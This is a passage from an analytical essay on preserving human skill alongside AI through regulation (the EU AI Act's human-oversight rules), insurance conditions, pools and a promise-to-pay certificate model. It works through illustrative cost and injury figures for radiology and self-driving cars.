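None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as the courts and electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital that buys a scan reader in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14. The same regulation weakened employers' duty to make sure that staff understand AI, and now requires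 only that they take measures to support that understanding. Staff who understand AI may still be unable to read a scan without it.

Whether these rules preserve skill depends on the person's daily work. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that both articles treat human involvement too simply. They distinguish three kinds of involvement, using the example of a driver and a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route and the driver can only accept or reject it. In endpoint action, she picks from several routes. In involved interaction, she works out the journey with the planner, including where and when to travel and how many stops to make.

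A driver who only accepts or rejects routes may stay good at spotting a bad one but gets no practice at planning them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system as well as stop it, but they can have that power for years without using it. The Act requires the organisation using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't require them to handle a minimum number of cases unaided or pass a test with the system switched off. An employer could therefore comply by using overseers who were skilled when they started but have only supervised since.

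More human involvement would also make it harder for a malpractice insurer to work out whose mistake to charge for. Chiodo and colleagues find that as a person and a machine exchange more work, it becomes easier to explain how they reached a decision but harder to say who was responsible for it.

### Training conditions, discounts and pools

Aviation is a precedent for tying insurance cover to practice. Under American rules, a pilot may carry passengers only if she has made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. To fly on instruments, she must have completed six instrument approaches in the previous six months, either in flight or in an approved simulator. Aircraft insurers commonly add their own conditions. A policy for a privately owned plane may name the approved pilots or set minimum flying hours, and insurers of small jets often require simulator training every year. If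 someone who doesn't meet the conditions crashes the plane, the insurer can often refuse to pay.

These conditions are easy to enforce because pilots keep logbooks and good simulators exist. It is hard to tell how much safety the insurers added beyond the regulators' rules. The rules also have not solved the problem of automation. Froomkin and colleagues cite a 2013 report that American regulators were worried about pilots' ability to fly by hand in emergencies or take over from the autopilot.

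An insurer of radiologists could copy the idea by requiring a certain number of unaided readings a year and regular drills with the AI turned off. Singh and colleagues list similar measures that institutions already use. Some institutions reserve certain work to be done without AI or require staff to handle a minimum number of cases before they can use it, and others have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Shell requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before using AI. An insurer could make any of these measures a condition of cover or offer a discount for them.

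The discount can be no larger than the claims that practice prevents. In the earlier rescue example, practice saved an average of $200,000 each time the machine failed. A clinic with 20,000 jobs a year and a machine that fails once in 100,000 jobs averages one failure every five years, so practice saves its insurer $40,000 a year. That would pay for four days of drills at $10,000 a day. If the machine fails once in a million jobs, the most the insurer can offer is $4,000, which is less than the price of one day, so the drills stop. An insurer that pays for training may also lose the customer to a competitor before the next failure.

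Other measures help people who cannot find insurance they can afford. In the mid-1970s, when many American malpractice insurers raised their prices sharply or stopped selling, states set up joint underwriting associations, which made insurers share the business of covering doctors. A similar pool could cover people who still drive or diagnose without a machine, whether or not its prices were capped.

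Suppose there are 1,000 drivers in all, and it costs $1,200 a year to insure a human driver and $400 to insure a self-driving car. A state caps the human driver's price at $800, and owners of self-driving cars make up the difference through a levy.

| People who still drive | Levy per self-driving car | Price of insuring a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $400 | $800 |
| 100 | $44 | $444 |
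| 10 | $4 | $404 |

The levy removes any difference in price when 500 people still drive, and letting people continue costs almost nothing when only ten do. A state could therefore wait until there are few human drivers before capping their premiums, although by then many people who would have liked to keep driving might have stopped. If it sets a cap without a levy, insurers lose $400 on each human driver and will try to avoid selling to them.

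The drawback is that the levy makes people in safer cars pay for a more dangerous choice. At the crash rates that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo and for people driving in the same areas, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have about one more police-reportable crash every 36 years than if Waymo drove those miles. A pool can limit the harm if it still charges careless drivers more than careful ones. For doctors, a pool is only a partial solution because it doesn't address wages.

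### A promise to pay as proof of skill

A client who wants a firm whose staff can take over when the machine fails has trouble telling which firms qualify, since a machine can write an equally polished report for any of them. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) proposes that a firm could prove its skill by promising to pay damages if the machine fails and the firm's staff do not rescue the job. This promise costs less for a firm with practised staff, because it expects to pay damages less often than an unskilled competitor would.

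The promise works as a certificate only for a certain range of client stakes. If too little is at stake, clients won't pay enough extra to make the promise worthwhile for a skilled firm. If too much is at stake, they will pay so much that an unskilled firm makes the same promise and accepts the damages. Bauer shows that the widest range a single certificate can cover, measured by how much clients value the extra skill, is

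width = t × Δρ × (W + (1 + λ) × q × K)

where t is the chance that the machine fails in a way the client could prove, and Δρ is how much more often skilled staff rescue a failed job. W is the capital that the firm itself puts behind the promise, K is the amount the insurer can pay, and λ is the insurer's loading. The important term is q, the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the firm really is. An auditor might look at training logs, staffing rosters and drills. If the insurer never audits, q is zero, and its capital drops out of the formula.

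Suppose a firm has $1 million and faces one provable machine failure a year. Skilled staff fail to rescue 20 percent of such jobs, and unskilled staff fail to rescue 80 percent. If the firm promises $1 million and bears the full amount itself, it expects to pay $200,000 a year with skilled staff and $800,000 with unskilled staff. That $600,000 difference deters unskilled firms from making the same promise. Now suppose an insurer covers 90 percent of a $10 million promise and charges every firm the same premium. Each firm still bears $1 million itself, so the difference is still $600,000. The premium makes the promise more expensive for skilled and unskilled firms alike, which shifts the certificate towards clients with more at stake but does not help clients tell more firms apart.

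In Bauer's illustration, the firm's capital is 1.2 units, the insurer's capacity is 1.8 and the loading is 25 percent. The bracket in the formula is 1.2 without audits and 3.45 with perfect audits. Doubling the insurer's capacity raises the value with perfect audits to 5.7 but doesn't change the value without audits.

Audits also let the skilled firm keep more of what the certificate earns. Under class rating without audits, it keeps only 49 percent in the illustration, because it pays towards the claims of unskilled firms. Perfect audits raise that to 97 percent. Audits also affect whether a firm keeps its staff practised, because a firm that pays the same premium whether or not it does so gains less from the effort.

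The insurer has no reason of its own to audit, because audits cost money and eliminate the extra premium that skilled firms pay under class rating. Bauer suggests a policy in which firms pay separately for an audit and can show their clients what standard of audit they bought, but notes that no such policy exists. The insurer would have to keep some of the audit's findings from clients, because clients who could learn each firm's skill from the insurer would have little use for the firm's own promise.

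Better machines would also weaken the scheme. As machines improve, an unskilled firm can rescue more failed jobs with their help, so Δρ shrinks and certificates become worthwhile only for clients with more and more at stake. Bauer shows that no insurance arrangement can prevent this.

All of this is theory by a single author at a consultancy, Aegis Compliance and Strategies, and builds on four of the author's own papers. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the predictions. Even in the model, firms may settle on making no promises. The central point about audits, that an insurer that charges everyone the same cannot reward skill, seems fairly robust because it follows from simple arithmetic. Bauer suggests testing it on the AI exclusions of 2026. Losing cover should narrow the range of jobs that firms can guarantee if insurers audit their customers, but if they don't, it should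 reduce the size of the largest guaranteed job without narrowing the range.

### Injuries now against a fallback later

Every scheme that keeps people deciding faces the objection that, if the machine is safer, somebody gets hurt who would otherwise have been fine. Having a person review the machine's decisions does not always prevent this, because the reviewer can overrule the machine when it is right and harm the patient as a result. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the stronger.

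We can use the invented clinic's error rates to calculate how many injuries a practised backup prevents. Suppose a hospital group reads a million scans a year and every claim represents one injury. The machine alone would injure 25 patients a year, a radiologist alone 50, and the machine with a careful reviewer 20. The shared fault from the rescue example, which occurs once in ten years, would add an average of two injuries a year if the backup is practised and six if it is not.

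| Who reads the scans | Ordinary injuries per year | Injuries from the shared fault | Total | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, unpractised backup | 25 | 6 | 31 | – |
| Radiologist alone reads every scan | 50 | 0 | 50 | $25 million |
| Radiologist alone reads 2 percent, machine the rest | 25.5 | 2 | 27.5 | $0.5 million |
| Machine reads everything, radiologist also reads 2 percent before seeing its result | 25 | 2 | 27 | $0.6 million |
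| Machine plus careful reviewer on every scan | 20 | 2 | 22 | $15 million |

The objection is right about the second row, since giving every scan back to radiologists would remove the danger of a shared fault but injure 19 more people a year. It is much weaker against sampling. A radiologist who reads 2 percent of scans alone injures one extra patient every two years, but the practice she gets prevents four injuries a year on average. She would have to read 16 percent of scans alone before the extra injuries cancelled the benefit.

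Even the harm to that one extra patient can be avoided if the radiologist reads the scan first and then compares her answer with the machine's. She gets the practice, and the patient still gets the machine's reading. This costs $100,000 more than letting her read alone, because the hospital pays for both readings, but it prevents an average of half an injury a year, which saves $200,000 at $400,000 a claim. Altogether the scheme costs $600,000 and prevents $1.6 million of claims. It would save money as long as the shared fault struck more than once in about 27 years.

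Reviewing every scan, the remedy Froomkin and colleagues prefer, prevents the most injuries if the reviewer is careful. Compared with sampling, it prevents five more injuries a year and costs another $14.4 million, or $2.9 million per additional injury prevented. No insurer would pay that to avoid a $400,000 claim. The public might, because some of these patients would die and American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. But if reviewers made the machine's results slightly worse, so that one scan in 35,000 injured someone, the total would be about 30.6 injuries, and the hospital would have spent $15 million to prevent less than half an injury.

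These results depend on whether 2 percent is enough. That is 20,000 scans, or 1,000 for each of 20 radiologists, which would be a tenth of a full year's work. Bauer points out that no study has measured how the amount of practice affects the share of errors people catch. Without that measurement, an insurer has no sound way to decide how many unaided cases to require. A hospital group could start to find out by giving some of its radiologists 500 scans a year and others 2,000, then testing all of them with the machine off.

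Simulation involves no patients and lets people practise handling failures that are too rare to wait for. Grid operators already practise for blackouts this way. But trainers can only simulate faults that they have thought of and that somebody knows how to answer. The Finnish accountants could not have practised for an adjustment they had never heard of. People who read live cases before seeing the machine's result are more likely to find a fault nobody expected.

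Sampling and simulation keep people in practice but leave the decision with the machine. That is enough for a hospital that needs somebody to read scans during a breakdown, provided those people also have the authority to switch the machine off. It does not help a patient who wants a doctor to decide, or someone who wants to drive. A trained passenger still could not take over a robotaxi with no steering wheel, so the case for keeping human drivers insured has to rest on their freedom to drive. The decision itself is what matters for judges, because a judge who practised on old cases while a machine decided the real ones could no longer rule in anyone's favour, even if she stayed as skilled as ever.
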